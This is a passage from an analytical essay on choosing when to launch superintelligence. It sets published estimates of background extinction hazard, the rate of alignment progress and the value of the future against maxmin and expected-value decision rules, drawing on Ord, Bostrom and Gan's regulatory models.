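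If the risks are independent, those other than AI combine to 8.7 percent a century. This is equivalent to a constant yearly rate of −ln(1 − 0.087)/100, or about 0.09 percent. Nearly three quarters of it comes from engineered pandemics and dangers that Ord does not identify. The risks that accumulate steadily in the present world, such as nuclear war and asteroids, come to only 0.003 percent a year. McAleese writes that if these were the only risks besides AI, humanity could delay superintelligence for 1,000 years without losing much.

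Most of Ord's non-AI risk is therefore step risk from other new technologies, and spreading it evenly over the century is a simplification. If a dangerous technology is certain to arrive in 2040, a planner choosing between 2050 and 2060 has no reason to count its step risk, because both dates come after it arrives. The even rate makes sense only if the technology might arrive at any time. McAleese also points out that governments could slow those technologies along with AI, which would lower δ without a transition. The hazard therefore depends partly on what else people do while they wait.

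ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins stress how subjective these figures are. Ord claims only that they are the right order of magnitude. That is too imprecise for choosing a date. If the true figure could be up to three times higher or lower than 0.09 percent, the best delay in the running example could be anywhere from 26 to 130 years. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that the philosopher David Thorstad thinks Ord's estimates for climate change and engineered pandemics are too high. Biosecurity researchers have called the probability of extinction from a bioweapon extremely low, though not zero. Leaving out engineered pandemics would reduce Ord's rate to a little under 0.06 percent and lengthen the wait by about 20 years.

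In a 2008 survey, experts on global catastrophic risk put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 19 percent, or about 0.23 percent a year. They attributed most of that risk to emerging or future technologies, including AI, so the removable part must be lower.

Forecasting tournaments are a more systematic source. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) uses the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which recruited 170 people. Half were superforecasters, people with a good record on short-term forecasts, and half were specialists in the risks. They debated 59 questions, first within their own group and then together, and could revise their answers after each stage.

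By the end they still disagreed widely. The specialists' median chance that an engineered pathogen will kill more than 1 percent of humanity was 1.22 percent by 2030, 8 percent by 2050 and 10.25 percent by 2100. These answers imply a rate of about 0.36 percent a year between 2030 and 2050, and 0.05 percent a year after that. The superforecasters' medians were 0.25, 1.5 and 4 percent, which imply 0.06 and then 0.05 percent. (The conversion is rough, because the median forecaster may be a different person for each date.)

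Most pandemics on that scale would leave nearly everyone alive, and the groups disagree much more about extinction. Clancy estimates that the specialists' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk from advanced biotechnology 140 times higher than the superforecasters' do. When δ is small compared with g, multiplying δ by 140 brings the launch forward by ln(140)/g, or almost 250 years if g is 2 percent. Other hazards would narrow the difference, but the choice of which group to believe still matters more than almost any refinement of the model.

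Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, who have the better general record. But nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions, and the tournament's accuracy prizes covered only questions that would be settled by 2024 or 2030. A maxmin planner who admits both groups into the ambiguity set will use the specialists' figure, so the planner has to decide whether the specialists belong in the set, but not which group is more credible.

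The next table treats several of these figures as the top of the range, with p0 at 20 percent and g at 2 percent.

| Source of the figure | What it covers | Yearly rate | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, loosest bound | Natural extinction | 0.007% | 201 years |
| McAleese, from Ord | State risks other than AI | 0.003% | 245 years |
| Ord | All existential risks except AI | 0.09% | 77 years |
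| 2008 survey | Extinction from any cause, including AI | 0.23% | 33 years |
| Rule of three, 81 years | Human-made hazards since 1945 | 3.7% | none |

The last row mostly reflects how short the record is. Leaving it aside, a planner who relied on published estimates would probably set the top of the range between 0.1 percent and a few tenths of a percent. The launch date is very sensitive to the bound in this region. A planner who chose 0.5 percent to be cautious would launch today.

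### Averaging the estimates

A planner who maximises expected value would give each estimate a probability and average over them. The average behaves in a way that is easy to miss. Suppose the true hazard is either 0.01 percent or 1 percent a year, with equal odds. The average today is 0.505 percent. After a century, a world with the higher hazard has only a 37 percent chance of still being there, while a world with the lower one has a 99 percent chance. Survival therefore shifts the odds towards the lower figure, and the expected hazard for a world that has lasted 100 years is

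(0.990 × 0.01% + 0.368 × 1%) / (0.990 + 0.368) = 0.28%

After 500 years, the average hazard among the surviving worlds is 0.017 percent. The two possible hazards stay the same, but most high-hazard worlds have ended by then, so the average moves towards the bottom of the range.

The planner can take this into account before seeing who survives. Suppose p0 is 50 percent and g is 2 percent. A planner who treats the hazard as fixed at its average of 0.505 percent launches in year 45. One who averages correctly launches in year 59, because later years matter mainly if the hazard is low. The maxmin planner uses 1 percent throughout and launches in year 20.

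The contrast is greater if the planner thinks the higher hazard very unlikely. With only a one in a thousand chance that the hazard is 1 percent, the averaging planner waits about 230 years. The maxmin planner still launches in year 20, because 1 percent is in the set. An unreliable or eccentric estimate therefore has little effect on the averaging planner's date if it gets a small weight, but it can determine the maxmin planner's date by itself. This may be the best practical reason for a maxmin planner to be strict about which estimates of δ to admit.

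### A hazard that rises and falls

A single range treats the hazard as constant, but many people who think existential risk is high also think it is temporary. On this view, often called the time of perils, humanity has become powerful enough to destroy itself but not yet careful enough to avoid doing so, and the danger will pass if humanity survives the next few centuries.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, explain why anyone who hopes for a very long future has to believe that the hazard will eventually fall towards zero. The chance of surviving indefinitely is exp(−X), where X is the sum of the hazard over all future time. If the hazard stays above some positive level forever, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Stopping all technological progress would not prevent this, because the hazard would stay at its present level permanently.

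They also offer an economic reason to expect a fall even without superintelligence. In their model, the hazard is proportional to A^α·x^β, where A is the level of technology and x is the fraction of possible consumption that society does not give up for safety. If people consume everything they can, x stays at 1 and the hazard rises with technology. If they instead hold consumption steady as technology improves, x falls in proportion to 1/A and the hazard changes as A^(α−β), which falls because the model assumes β is larger than α. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they are willing to give up more consumption for safety. Under the best policy, the hazard can therefore rise at first and then fall.

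Thorstad complains that people have mostly asserted the time of perils without defending it. He also criticised the model in an earlier draft of the paper, though Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the current version avoids the problem. The model does give a mechanism, with parallels in how rich countries have dealt with pollution. But it assumes a planner who chooses safety policy well, so it is less informative about governments that compete with each other or ignore the danger. Thorstad's doubts affect δ in two ways. If Ord's estimates are too high, the top of the range should come down. If there is no good reason to expect the danger to pass, the planner cannot assume that the hazard, whatever its size, will be brief.

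How long the background hazard lasts can matter as much as how high it is. In the earlier example, with p0 at 20 percent and g at 2 percent, a permanent hazard of 0.4 percent makes year 9 the best launch date, with a value of 80.3. If the hazard instead falls to 0.05 percent after 30 years, year 9 is still better than the dates just after it, but waiting becomes worthwhile again once the hazard has fallen, and the best date is year 105, with a value of 83.3. A constant hazard cannot produce a later peak like this. However, a planner who waits until year 105 is relying on the fall. If the hazard stays at 0.4 percent, launching then is worth only 64.0.

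A maxmin planner who allows for both a permanent hazard of 0.4 percent and a time of perils launches in year 9, because the permanent hazard is at least as bad at every date. Evidence for a time of perils therefore delays the launch only if it is strong enough for the planner to exclude the permanent hazard from the set. But a temporary rise in the hazard can bring the launch forward even if the planner excludes nothing. Bostrom expects that if mortality changes sharply when AI approaches human level, it is more likely to rise than fall, and the specialists' forecasts for engineered pandemics put the highest rates between 2030 and 2050. A planner who based the range on the hazard in 2026 would leave out both of these possible rises.

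## Choosing the range for alignment progress

A maxmin planner's launch date depends on the lowest progress rate g in the range, and if that rate is zero the planner launches today. The planner could start from a survival record when setting the range for the background hazard, but there is no similar record for g, because nobody can observe a probability of catastrophe or its decline. The planner has to set the range for g from indirect signs and other people's judgments.

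### What g has to measure

The progress rate, g, is the proportional fall in the probability of catastrophe for each year the planner delays the launch. If a launch today had a 20 percent chance of ending in catastrophe and a launch next year had a 19 percent chance, g would be ln(20/19), or about 5 percent. Papers, benchmark scores and fixes for known failures are much easier to measure than g, but they are evidence about g only to the extent that they concern the failures that would cause a catastrophe.

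Suppose that 2 of the 20 points of risk come from failures that current tests can detect, and 18 from failures that they miss. If researchers eliminate nine tenths of the detectable failures in a year, their test results will be excellent, but the risk will fall only to 18.2 percent, so g will be about 9 percent that year. Eliminating the rest the next year will lower the risk only to 18 percent, so g will be about 1 percent. If the shares were reversed, the first year's work would cut the risk to 3.8 percent with exactly the same test results.

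Better tests would be of limited help. In one of Bostrom's models, researchers run a new test each time safety work has lowered the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its true risk of catastrophe. Real tests are unlikely to track the risk so closely. Yet even with these tests, a fall in risk from 20 to 10 percent raises the chance of a pass only from 80 to 90 percent. Researchers would need something like 70 or 80 tests for the results to favour the right figure over the wrong one by 20 to 1, and in the model they run about three while the risk falls that far. Bostrom accepts that such tests can identify a terrible system but usually can't distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

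The planner can instead ask people for their estimates. Getting g takes two answers from the same person, one for the risk of a launch now and one for the risk of a launch after a stated delay. A single estimate bears on p0 but not on g. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites several single estimates. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5 to 10 percent.

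Such pairs would have to be very precise. Someone who gives 20 percent for a launch now and 15 percent for a launch in five years implies a g of 5.8 percent. But if that person rounds to the nearest five points, the unrounded answers could be as close as 17.5 and 17.5 or as far apart as 22.5 and 12.5, so g could be anything from zero to 12 percent. Rounding alone would leave the planner unsure whether to wait at all.

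The fall in risk must also come from the delay, not from extra effort the planner could make anyway. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers an AI lab that moves computing power from its paying customers to safety research without slowing its development. In that scenario, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent for someone who starts from a lower estimate. Both reductions cut the underlying hazard nearly in half without changing the launch date, so they belong in p0. A planner who compared a careless launch today with a careful one in two years would wrongly credit the whole difference to waiting.

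### A rate fitted to two judgments

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives an explicit figure for the progress rate and the assumptions needed to derive it. Gan, an economist, models the takeoff period between the arrival of an AI that fully automates software engineering and the arrival of one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. During this period, a lab divides its growing computing power, or compute, among customers, capability research and safety research.

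The main inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and in August 2026 published proposals for pacing American AI companies. In the group's worked example, the takeoff period lasts 18 months at full speed and has a 75 percent chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control. The group puts the chance at about 40 percent under a safety-case regime, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it.

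In Gan's model, the monthly hazard at any moment is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × exp(−S)

Here F is the capability of the lab's best model, on a scale from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the second, and the pace is how fast F is rising. The function h is the danger of running a model of that capability for a month, and k is the danger of each step to a stronger one. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding ln 2 (about 0.69) to S halves every later hazard, so S lowers the hazard in the same way as gT in p0·exp(−gT).

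To fit the rate, Gan first converts each probability P into a total hazard of −ln(1 − P), which is 1.386 for 75 percent and 0.511 for 40 percent. Gan then assumes that the safety-case regime has the same effect as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, during which safety research keeps its usual 5 percent of compute and the stock of compute stays constant. The lab's existing model adds 0.018 to the total hazard during the pause, so the knowledge gained in those 12 months has to reduce the remaining hazard from 1.386 to 0.493, a factor of 0.356. S must therefore grow by 0.0861 a month, which means that each month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

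Over a year this comes to 1.03, about 50 times the 2 percent in the running example. A planner has to adjust the figure before using it as g, because Gan's knowledge lowers the hazard, while g lowers the probability. The two are almost the same when the risk is small, but not when it is 75 percent. A fall from 75 to 40 percent in one year gives a g of ln(75/40), or 0.63.

The length of the pause is Gan's own assumption, and the fitted rate depends on it. The next table repeats the calculation with other pauses and outcomes, always starting from 75 percent.

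| Assumed pause | Risk afterward | Yearly rate, on hazard | Yearly rate, on probability (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 40% | 2.03 | 1.26 |
| 12 months (Gan) | 40% | 1.03 | 0.63 |
| 24 months | 40% | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| 12 months | 60% | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| 12 months | 70% | 0.16 | 0.07 |

If a forecaster thought the regime would achieve only a seventh as much, lowering the risk from 75 to 70 percent, the implied g would be 7 percent. Gan says the numbers follow from the AI Futures Project's judgments and are not estimates.

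Bostrom's timing results cover rates of progress that remove anywhere from 1 percent or less to 99 percent of the remaining risk each year. In Gan's fit, the hazard falls by 64 percent each year, which is in the upper part of that range. Gan's rate applies when AI systems are already doing much of the research, while Bostrom's simplest model applies one rate from today onward.

Bostrom doubts that a single rate can be right for the whole wait. He expects moderate progress until fully capable systems exist, since researchers cannot study those systems before then. He then expects a burst of progress lasting weeks to months, as researchers probe the real system and use it to speed up their own work. After that, he suggests about a year of fast progress, several years at roughly the original pace, and very slow progress from then on. A rate near 1 a year and a rate near 2 percent could therefore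 both be correct at different times.

A planner who averages fast and slow periods of progress together can wait far too long. Suppose p0 is 50 percent, δ is 0.4 percent, and g is 100 percent for one year and 2 percent after that. The risk drops to 18 percent in the first year, and the best launch date is in year 6. Over the first ten years, g averages 11.8 percent. A planner who treated that average as constant would wait 23 years and expect to launch at a risk of 3 percent, but the true risk would still be 12 percent.

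### The progress that two promises require

Gan fits the rate to work out how far progress could fall short of it before a regulator has to break one of two promises. The first is to keep the monthly hazard for the industry at or below 0.0492, or about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. The second is that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. This deadline represents the lead over a rival. The AI Futures Project puts the leading country's lead at four to eight months, and estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

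The regulator has to keep both promises at every rate of progress it cannot rule out. Gan calls the lowest of these rates the productivity bound and expresses it as a fraction of the fitted rate, so it is the same as the lower end of an ambiguity set for g. The minimum follows from four steps.

1. With no safety knowledge, simply running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Getting under the ceiling takes ln(57), or 4.05, units of knowledge, which is 5.8 halvings.
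2. Putting all compute into safety research multiplies its share by 20, but multiplies learning by only 2.74. In the scenario, half of all learning needs no dedicated compute, because the lab learns from watching its deployed models, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share (0.5 + 0.5 × √20 = 2.74).
3. The fastest possible learning at the fitted rate is therefore 0.0861 × 2.74, or 0.236 a month. Building up 4.05 takes at least 17.2 months.
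4. The deadline allows 30 months, 18 for the takeoff period and 12 of delay. The fitted rate can therefore be too high by a factor of up to 30/17.2, and the lowest workable rate is 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the fitted value.

If alignment progress is below 0.57 (4.8 percent of later hazard a month), no policy can keep both promises. Slowing down or reordering the research doesn't help, because the lab still has to produce the knowledge and cannot produce it faster.

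Reaching 0.57 isn't enough either, since the calculation assumes that safety research uses all the compute for the whole 30 months, leaving none for building the final model. Gan therefore looks for a workable policy, in which the lab spends 12 months only on safety research and then follows its original development path a year late. Compute has quadrupled in the meantime, so developing at the original speed takes only 12.5 percent of it instead of 50 percent. The rest goes to safety research.

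Both promises hold under this policy if progress is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. The gap between 0.57 and 0.69 is mostly because the lower figure leaves out the danger of the last step up in capability. In the scenario, that step doubles the final hazard, so the lab needs to halve the hazard one more time. Gan cannot say whether any policy would work if progress falls between the two figures.

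The lower the rate of progress a regulator has to allow for, the more value customers lose to the guarantee. At 0.69, the policy loses them 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services, including everything they would have received in the first two years, and leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. If the regulator can rule out anything below the fitted rate, the policy of this kind with the smallest loss needs only 7.5 months of pure safety research, and customers lose 4.1 percent. It also leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, because it does only just enough to stay under the ceiling. Most of the loss under the stricter policy therefore comes from allowing for slow progress.

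These figures show how fast progress must be for the promises to hold, but they are not evidence that it will be that fast. A regulator who excluded rates below 0.57 because the promises would otherwise fail would be choosing the range to fit the conclusion. The bounds are also relative to a fitted value that nobody has measured, so the 0.57 is only as reliable as the 75 percent, the 40 percent and the 12-month pause. Gan finds that both bounds stay the same when the starting risk is 25, 10 or 5 percent, provided that the pause cuts the hazard in the same proportion and the ceiling shrinks to match. A takeoff period of 36 months lowers them to 0.50 and 0.59.

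The paper also has a single author, who used AI software to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulations, and who reports having checked all the output. The derivation of the lower bound is short enough to verify by hand. The service costs deserve less confidence because they depend on a simulation with many more assumptions, such as how much customers value better models.

### Whether the lower end can be zero or negative

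All of this assumes that the regulator can exclude very slow progress. If the rate could be arbitrarily close to zero, the regulator could not safely promise any ceiling below the final model's unprotected hazard. A year of delay might achieve nothing, or do harm, in several ways.

The simplest assumption is that safety research has no effect on the risk. Gan finds that, in this case, a lab that develops more slowly spends longer at every level of capability and gains no protection. In one policy, the regulator cuts capability research to 7.7 percent of compute, which stretches the takeoff period to 30 months and raises the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 80 percent. Making researchers work with AI models 21 months out of date raises the probability to about 92 percent.

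In W(T), the extra danger from running existing AI systems for longer belongs in δ rather than in a negative g, because a successful transition would end it (Gan assumes that the danger stops when the takeoff period does). A planner who lowered g as well would count it twice. The distinction matters because this danger grows with capability. At the start of the takeoff period, a month of ordinary safety research removes 0.119 of future hazard, while the month's exposure adds 0.002. From month 15.9, the exposure adds more hazard than the research removes, even at the full fitted rate. A regulator who pauses that late, with safety research at its usual share, makes catastrophe more likely even though the research is working as hoped.

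A complete 12-month pause at the very start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if safety research achieves nothing. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the lab gets through the later, more dangerous levels faster once it resumes. Waiting adds 0.028 to the total hazard, and the faster finish subtracts 0.201. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the probability of catastrophe instead.

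People who worry about a hardware overhang fear this kind of rapid catching up. Bostrom adds that algorithms may also improve during a pause, and that the world will have had no chance to get used to weaker systems when the pause ends. The AI Futures Project has a similar concern about compute left idle under an international agreement. Gan gets the opposite result by assuming that the danger of a step up in capability doesn't depend on how quickly the lab takes it. If taking the same steps faster is more dangerous, as Gan acknowledges it might be, the benefit shrinks and could become negative. Nobody has evidence that would settle this, so a planner who expects compute to pile up during the wait has reason to include negative values.

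Progress can also reverse because knowledge goes out of date. A method for controlling one generation of models may not work on the next. Gan models this by having knowledge decay as capability rises, so that half of it is lost between the first milestone and the second. With that change, the policy of learning first needs 1.07 times the fitted rate instead of 0.69 times, so it fails even if the AI Futures Project's judgments are right. Near the end of a full-speed takeoff period, capability rises so quickly that the lab loses knowledge about twice as fast as it gains it.

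This loss happens only while capability is advancing. If the planner halts development during the wait, knowledge accumulates as before, though the lab may still lose some of it when development resumes. The right value of g therefore depends on the kind of delay the planner is considering. It could be positive for a year in which nobody trains stronger models and negative for a year in which everybody does but nobody launches the final one.

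The last possibility is a race. Bostrom lists several ways for a pause to move development to less scrupulous developers, less cooperative states, covert programmes or the military. Suppose a year of safety work would cut the leading developer's risk from 40 to 15 percent, but a rival might launch during that year with a risk of 60 percent. If the rival has a 30 percent chance of launching, the overall risk after waiting is 28.5 percent, and g is 0.34 instead of the 0.98 it would be without a rival. If that chance is 60 percent, the overall risk is 42 percent and g is slightly negative, even though the safety research is equally successful. Only a planner who controls every launch in the world, rather than a single company or country, can ignore this effect. Gan's model represents the rival only through the deadline.

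To justify waiting, the planner has to rule out small positive rates as well as zero and negative ones. With δ at 0.4 percent and p0 at 20 percent, waiting makes sense only if g is above 1.6 percent, so the range has to exclude everything below that. This is a fairly weak requirement, because Gan's fitted rate could be about 60 times too high and waiting would still be worthwhile. If p0 is 75 percent, as the AI Futures Project thinks, the required rate is only 0.13 percent, and the fit could be more than 400 times too high. Someone who thinks the launch is very dangerous therefore needs to assume only a small positive rate of progress in safety research to favour some delay.

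The most natural argument for a positive lower end is that years of work on the actual systems should lower the risk at least a little. A planner who maximised expected value could accept that and still give zero progress a small probability. A maxmin planner doesn't weight possibilities by probability, so they must either exclude zero from the range or launch. They can strengthen the case for excluding it through the design of the delay, for example by halting the training of stronger models and agreeing with rivals to do the same, but no design can rule out the possibility that the research itself is useless.

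### Doubt about the rate and doubt about the form

A range for g covers uncertainty about how fast the risk falls, but not about whether it falls by the same proportion every year. Gan separates the two kinds of uncertainty by comparing policies in ten versions of the model. One is the baseline, three change only the rate, and six change how safety research works or when the danger occurs.

The table covers two of the policies. In the pause, the lab stops capability research for 12 months and moves the compute to safety research. In the ceiling policy, the lab slows down just enough to keep the hazard under a cap. In each version, Gan adjusts both policies so that they delay capability by at most a year, and the risk at full speed is 75 percent. Each figure is the number of percentage points by which the policy lowers the probability of catastrophe, so a negative figure means the policy raises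 it.

| Version | What changes | Pause with safety research | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 54.8 | 10.5 |
| A quarter of the fitted rate | Rate | 20.8 | −24.5 |
| Half the fitted rate | Rate | 35.0 | −20.8 |
| 1.5 times the fitted rate | Rate | 65.5 | 60.1 |
| Progress triples as capability rises | Form | 55.3 | 65.0 |
| Half of knowledge carries over | Form | 41.9 | −1.9 |
| Progress grows with total safety compute | Form | 67.8 | 73.7 |
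| A fifth of safety compute also advances capability | Form | 48.7 | −23.9 |
| A quarter of the hazard comes after the takeoff period | Form | 54.3 | 19.8 |
| The final model's hazard continues afterward | Form | 55.5 | 52.3 |

For the pause, the rate of alignment progress matters more than its form. The pause's benefit varies from 21 to 66 points across the rates and from 42 to 68 points across the forms. By contrast, the ceiling policy, which delays development mainly near the end, when the models are already dangerous to run, can do serious harm if the rate is low or if safety work also advances capability. A planner who has chosen a sensible kind of delay can therefore concentrate mostly on the rate, at least within these versions. One economist selected the versions, and none includes a rival or a danger that grows with the speed of development.

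The form of alignment progress matters more for the question of when to pause. In the baseline, it is best to pause at the beginning, whatever the constant rate, because early knowledge protects everything that follows. The beginning is still best if progress triples as capability rises. If half of the knowledge is lost, the best start moves to month 2, but the change gains almost nothing. If both are true, the best start is month 9, and the pause cuts the risk by 47.9 points instead of 44.8. This supports Bostrom's advice to save the pause for late in development, but only when later research is more productive and early research goes out of date.

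Gan also checks whether that later pause would keep the hazard under a ceiling. With both changes in the model, no starting date for a 12-month pause satisfies the original ceiling. If the regulator raises the ceiling to 0.15 a month, the pause has to start between months 13.5 and 15.8. An earlier pause builds too little lasting knowledge to protect the final models, and a later pause begins after the hazard has passed the ceiling. The starting date that minimises total risk can therefore violate a limit on monthly risk.

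When g is constant but unknown, the lowest g is the worst case at every date, but this no longer holds if the ambiguity set contains different forms of progress. Suppose p0 is 20 percent and δ is 0.2 percent. In one model, the risk falls by 2 percent a year indefinitely. In the other, safety researchers remove 30 percent of the risk in the first year and then make no more progress. The best date is year 39 in the first model and year 1 in the second. The first model gives the higher risk for waits of up to about 18 years, and the second gives the higher risk for longer waits. The maxmin planner therefore launches in year 18, where the two risks cross. A range of constant values for g would not show this crossing point.

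Gan's companion paper on the allocation of compute uses a different rule, minimax regret, to choose among policies without knowing how safety research works. The rule picks the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall relative to what one would have chosen with that knowledge. Gan finds that committing in advance to constant shares of compute leads to little regret in most of the cases tested. The exception is when safety work also advances capability. In that case, learning how safety research works changes which policies are feasible for the regulator.

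### What the evidence can exclude

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in September 2026 that slowing the growth of capabilities could give researchers another year or two for alignment, testing and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). His estimate covers the time available but not how much researchers would achieve in it. Starting from 20 percent, two years of progress would reduce the risk to 19.2 percent at 2 percent a year, or to 2.5 percent at a rate of 1.03.

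According to Gan, Amodei also believes that current AI models have greatly raised the productivity of safety research. This is more relevant, but it compares the present rate of progress with an earlier one that nobody knows. Take the running example with δ at 0.4 percent. If the old rate was 0.1 percent a year, a tenfold improvement gives 1 percent, which is still too slow to justify waiting. If the old rate was 1 percent, the same improvement gives 10 percent, which justifies a wait of 16 years. The claim is evidence against models in which progress never speeds up, but it doesn't by itself exclude any low value of g.

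The AI Futures Project's two judgments are closer to what the planner needs, because they give the risk with and without the regime. But the 40 percent is what the group expects, and a maxmin planner needs the worst result the group would take seriously. Using the fitted rate as the bottom of the range would treat a best guess as a guaranteed minimum. Gan likewise defines the productivity bound as the lowest rate the regulator cannot rule out, not as an average or a forecast. The group could supply the missing figure by saying how high the risk might still be after a year's pause if safety research went badly.

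Evidence about whether knowledge lasts would be easier to collect. Researchers could measure how well a safety method developed on one generation of models works on the next few. If it kept most of its effect, that would be evidence against the versions in which half of all knowledge disappears. If it failed, the planner would have a reason to keep those versions in the set, and perhaps to pause later. Either way, the planner would still need to know whether the method prevents the failures that lead to catastrophe, because a method that only fixes harmless faults contributes nothing to g, even if it works on every generation.

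## Choosing the range for the value of the future

In the basic model, the planner doesn't need a range for V, the value of the future after a successful transition, even though published estimates of V differ by many factors of ten. V multiplies the value of every launch date equally, so it doesn't affect which date is best. This holds only if V is positive, V is the same whenever the launch happens, and the years before the launch have no value of their own.

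### Counting the years before the launch

Let v be the value of one year before the transition. Waiting another year now brings in v as well as the benefit of a safer launch, so the planner waits as long as v + g·p·V is greater than δ·(1 − p)·V. The two sides are equal when the transition risk has fallen to

p* = (δ − v/V)/(g + δ)

and the delay is ln(p0/p*)/g. Only the ratio of V to v matters, so the planner can measure V in pre-transition years. The table gives illustrative results for a δ of 0.2 percent, a g of 2 percent and a p0 of 20 percent.

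| V, in pre-transition years | Transition risk at launch | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | – | never launch |
| 600 | 1.5% | 129 years |
| 1,000 | 4.5% | 74 years |
| 10,000 | 8.6% | 42 years |
| Unlimited | 9.1% | 39 years |

With a hazard of 0.2 percent a year, a world that never launches can expect to last 500 years. If a successful transition is also worth only 500 years, there is no reason to accept any risk to get it. As its value rises above 500 years, the delay shortens quickly, and past about 10,000 years it hardly changes.

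Expected value rises with the value of the future, V, at every launch date, so a maxmin planner uses the lowest V in the range and ignores the highest. A planner who maximises expected value can also ignore the top of the range with little loss, because going from 10,000 years to an unlimited future brings the launch forward by less than three years.

The lower end of the range for V also affects the conclusion that a planner should launch today if safety work might achieve nothing. If p0 is 90 percent and there is no progress, launching is worth a tenth of V and never launching is worth 500 years, so the planner launches only if V is certain to be above 5,000 years.

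Bostrom finds the same levelling off when he varies how much better life would be after the transition. With a 3 percent discount rate and safety work that removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, an immediate launch is best under his formula if the risk is below 15 percent and life afterward is no better than now. The threshold rises to 25 percent if life is twice as good, 32 percent if it is ten times as good, and only 34 percent if it is infinitely good. Above 34 percent, waiting a year is better however good life would be afterward, because the improved odds of a successful launch outweigh the losses from deaths and discounting.

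### How large the future might be

The best-known estimates are far above the region where V matters. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, starts from the roughly 10^13 stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. If each star could power 10^42 computations a second and a human mind needs 10^17, the supercluster could support 10^38 simulated lives per century. If it instead held ten billion biological humans per star, its population could be 10^23 at a time. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, puts the expected number of future lives at about 10^30, most of them digital. Around 100 billion people have lived so far. Extreme pessimism about the more expansive scenarios lowers Newberry's estimate only to about 10^28.

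In a much more modest scenario, which Bostrom called conservative in 2013, a billion people live on Earth for a billion years. If a future year of life counts the same as a present one, that future is worth about 125 million pre-transition years, given that about eight billion people are alive today. Replacing this figure with one based on Newberry's 10^30 lives would change the launch date in the table by less than two hours.

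The planner should therefore ask whether V could be as low as a few thousand years. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, gives reasons to think it could. People who make large estimates often assume that if humanity escapes one catastrophe, it will live out its full potential. But to have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving a billion years, or ten million centuries, humanity would need a risk of less than about two in a million per century. Many of the people who make these estimates put the risk this century at 15 to 20 percent.

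Thorstad's formula for the expected length of the future adds up the chances of surviving to the end of each century. The expected length is 400 years if the risk stays at 20 percent a century, and 9,900 years if it stays at 1 percent. At the present population and quality of life, V equals this length. A V of 400 years would mean never launching, while a V of 9,900 years would mean waiting 42 years.

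The 20 percent figure is hard to apply to V because it consists largely of dangers that a successful transition is supposed to end, and using it assumes that they continue. If existential risk is high now, an astronomical V depends on this being a time of perils, after which risk falls and stays low. *High risk, low reward* finds little support for this view. The planner's case for launching depends on a version of it, in which superintelligence ends the danger. A planner who doubts that superintelligence would make the world safe should therefore lower the bottom of the range for V and count less of the background hazard in δ.

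*Extinction risk and longtermism* replies that nobody knows enough to give long survival a very low probability. It adds that even a constant risk might be well below the 0.1 percent a year associated with the economist Nicholas Stern. Another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thinks that figure is at least ten times too high. If quality stays at its present level, Stern's rate gives a V of 1,000 years, and a rate ten times lower gives 10,000 years. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should average these values, which gives 5,500 years and a delay of 44 years. A maxmin planner who includes both values in the range has to use 1,000 years, which gives a delay of 74 years.

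The same difference weakens a common argument for a high V. In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Tarsney (2023) models how long the effects of present actions last when later events can cancel them. He calls these "exogenous nullifying events" (Global Priorities Institute, *Summary*). A later extinction, for example, would undo the benefit of preventing one now. In the model, the growth of civilisation raises the expected value of present actions, while the rising probability that such an event has already happened lowers it. Tarsney finds that the far future dominates for anyone willing to rely on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs, but that on some plausible views of the world the result depends heavily on those probabilities.

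A planner who maximises expected value can rely on small chances of vast futures. If there is a one in a million chance of a future worth 10^22 years, V is at least 10^16 years. A maxmin planner can't rely on that chance without first excluding every distribution that makes it zero. The bottom of the range therefore has to come from ordinary futures, in which people stay on Earth and live roughly as they do now. If a successful transition removed all the human-made dangers, even the loosest bound on natural extinction would allow a future of about 14,000 years, and the delay would be 41 years. A floor of 14,000 years seems reasonable for someone who believes the transition would remove those dangers, but that belief needs defending.

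### When waiting changes the future

V cancels only if it is the same for every launch date. In *Astronomical Waste*, it shrinks slightly with delay, because stars burn out while nobody is using their energy. Each second of delay loses over 10^13 potential lives on the most conservative estimate, but this is a tiny fraction of the total because galaxies last for billions of years. Bostrom calculates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The planner can ignore the waste in W(T), because it adds only about one part in a billion to δ.

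Changes in how well people use the future could matter far more. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) treats the value of the future as a product of several factors, so a civilisation that does well on most of them can still lose nearly all of that value by failing on one. If there were ten factors and humanity achieved half of what was possible on each, the future would be worth about a thousandth of the best one possible. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that even a world of abundance could contain a moral catastrophe, and that a near-ideal future is a narrow target.

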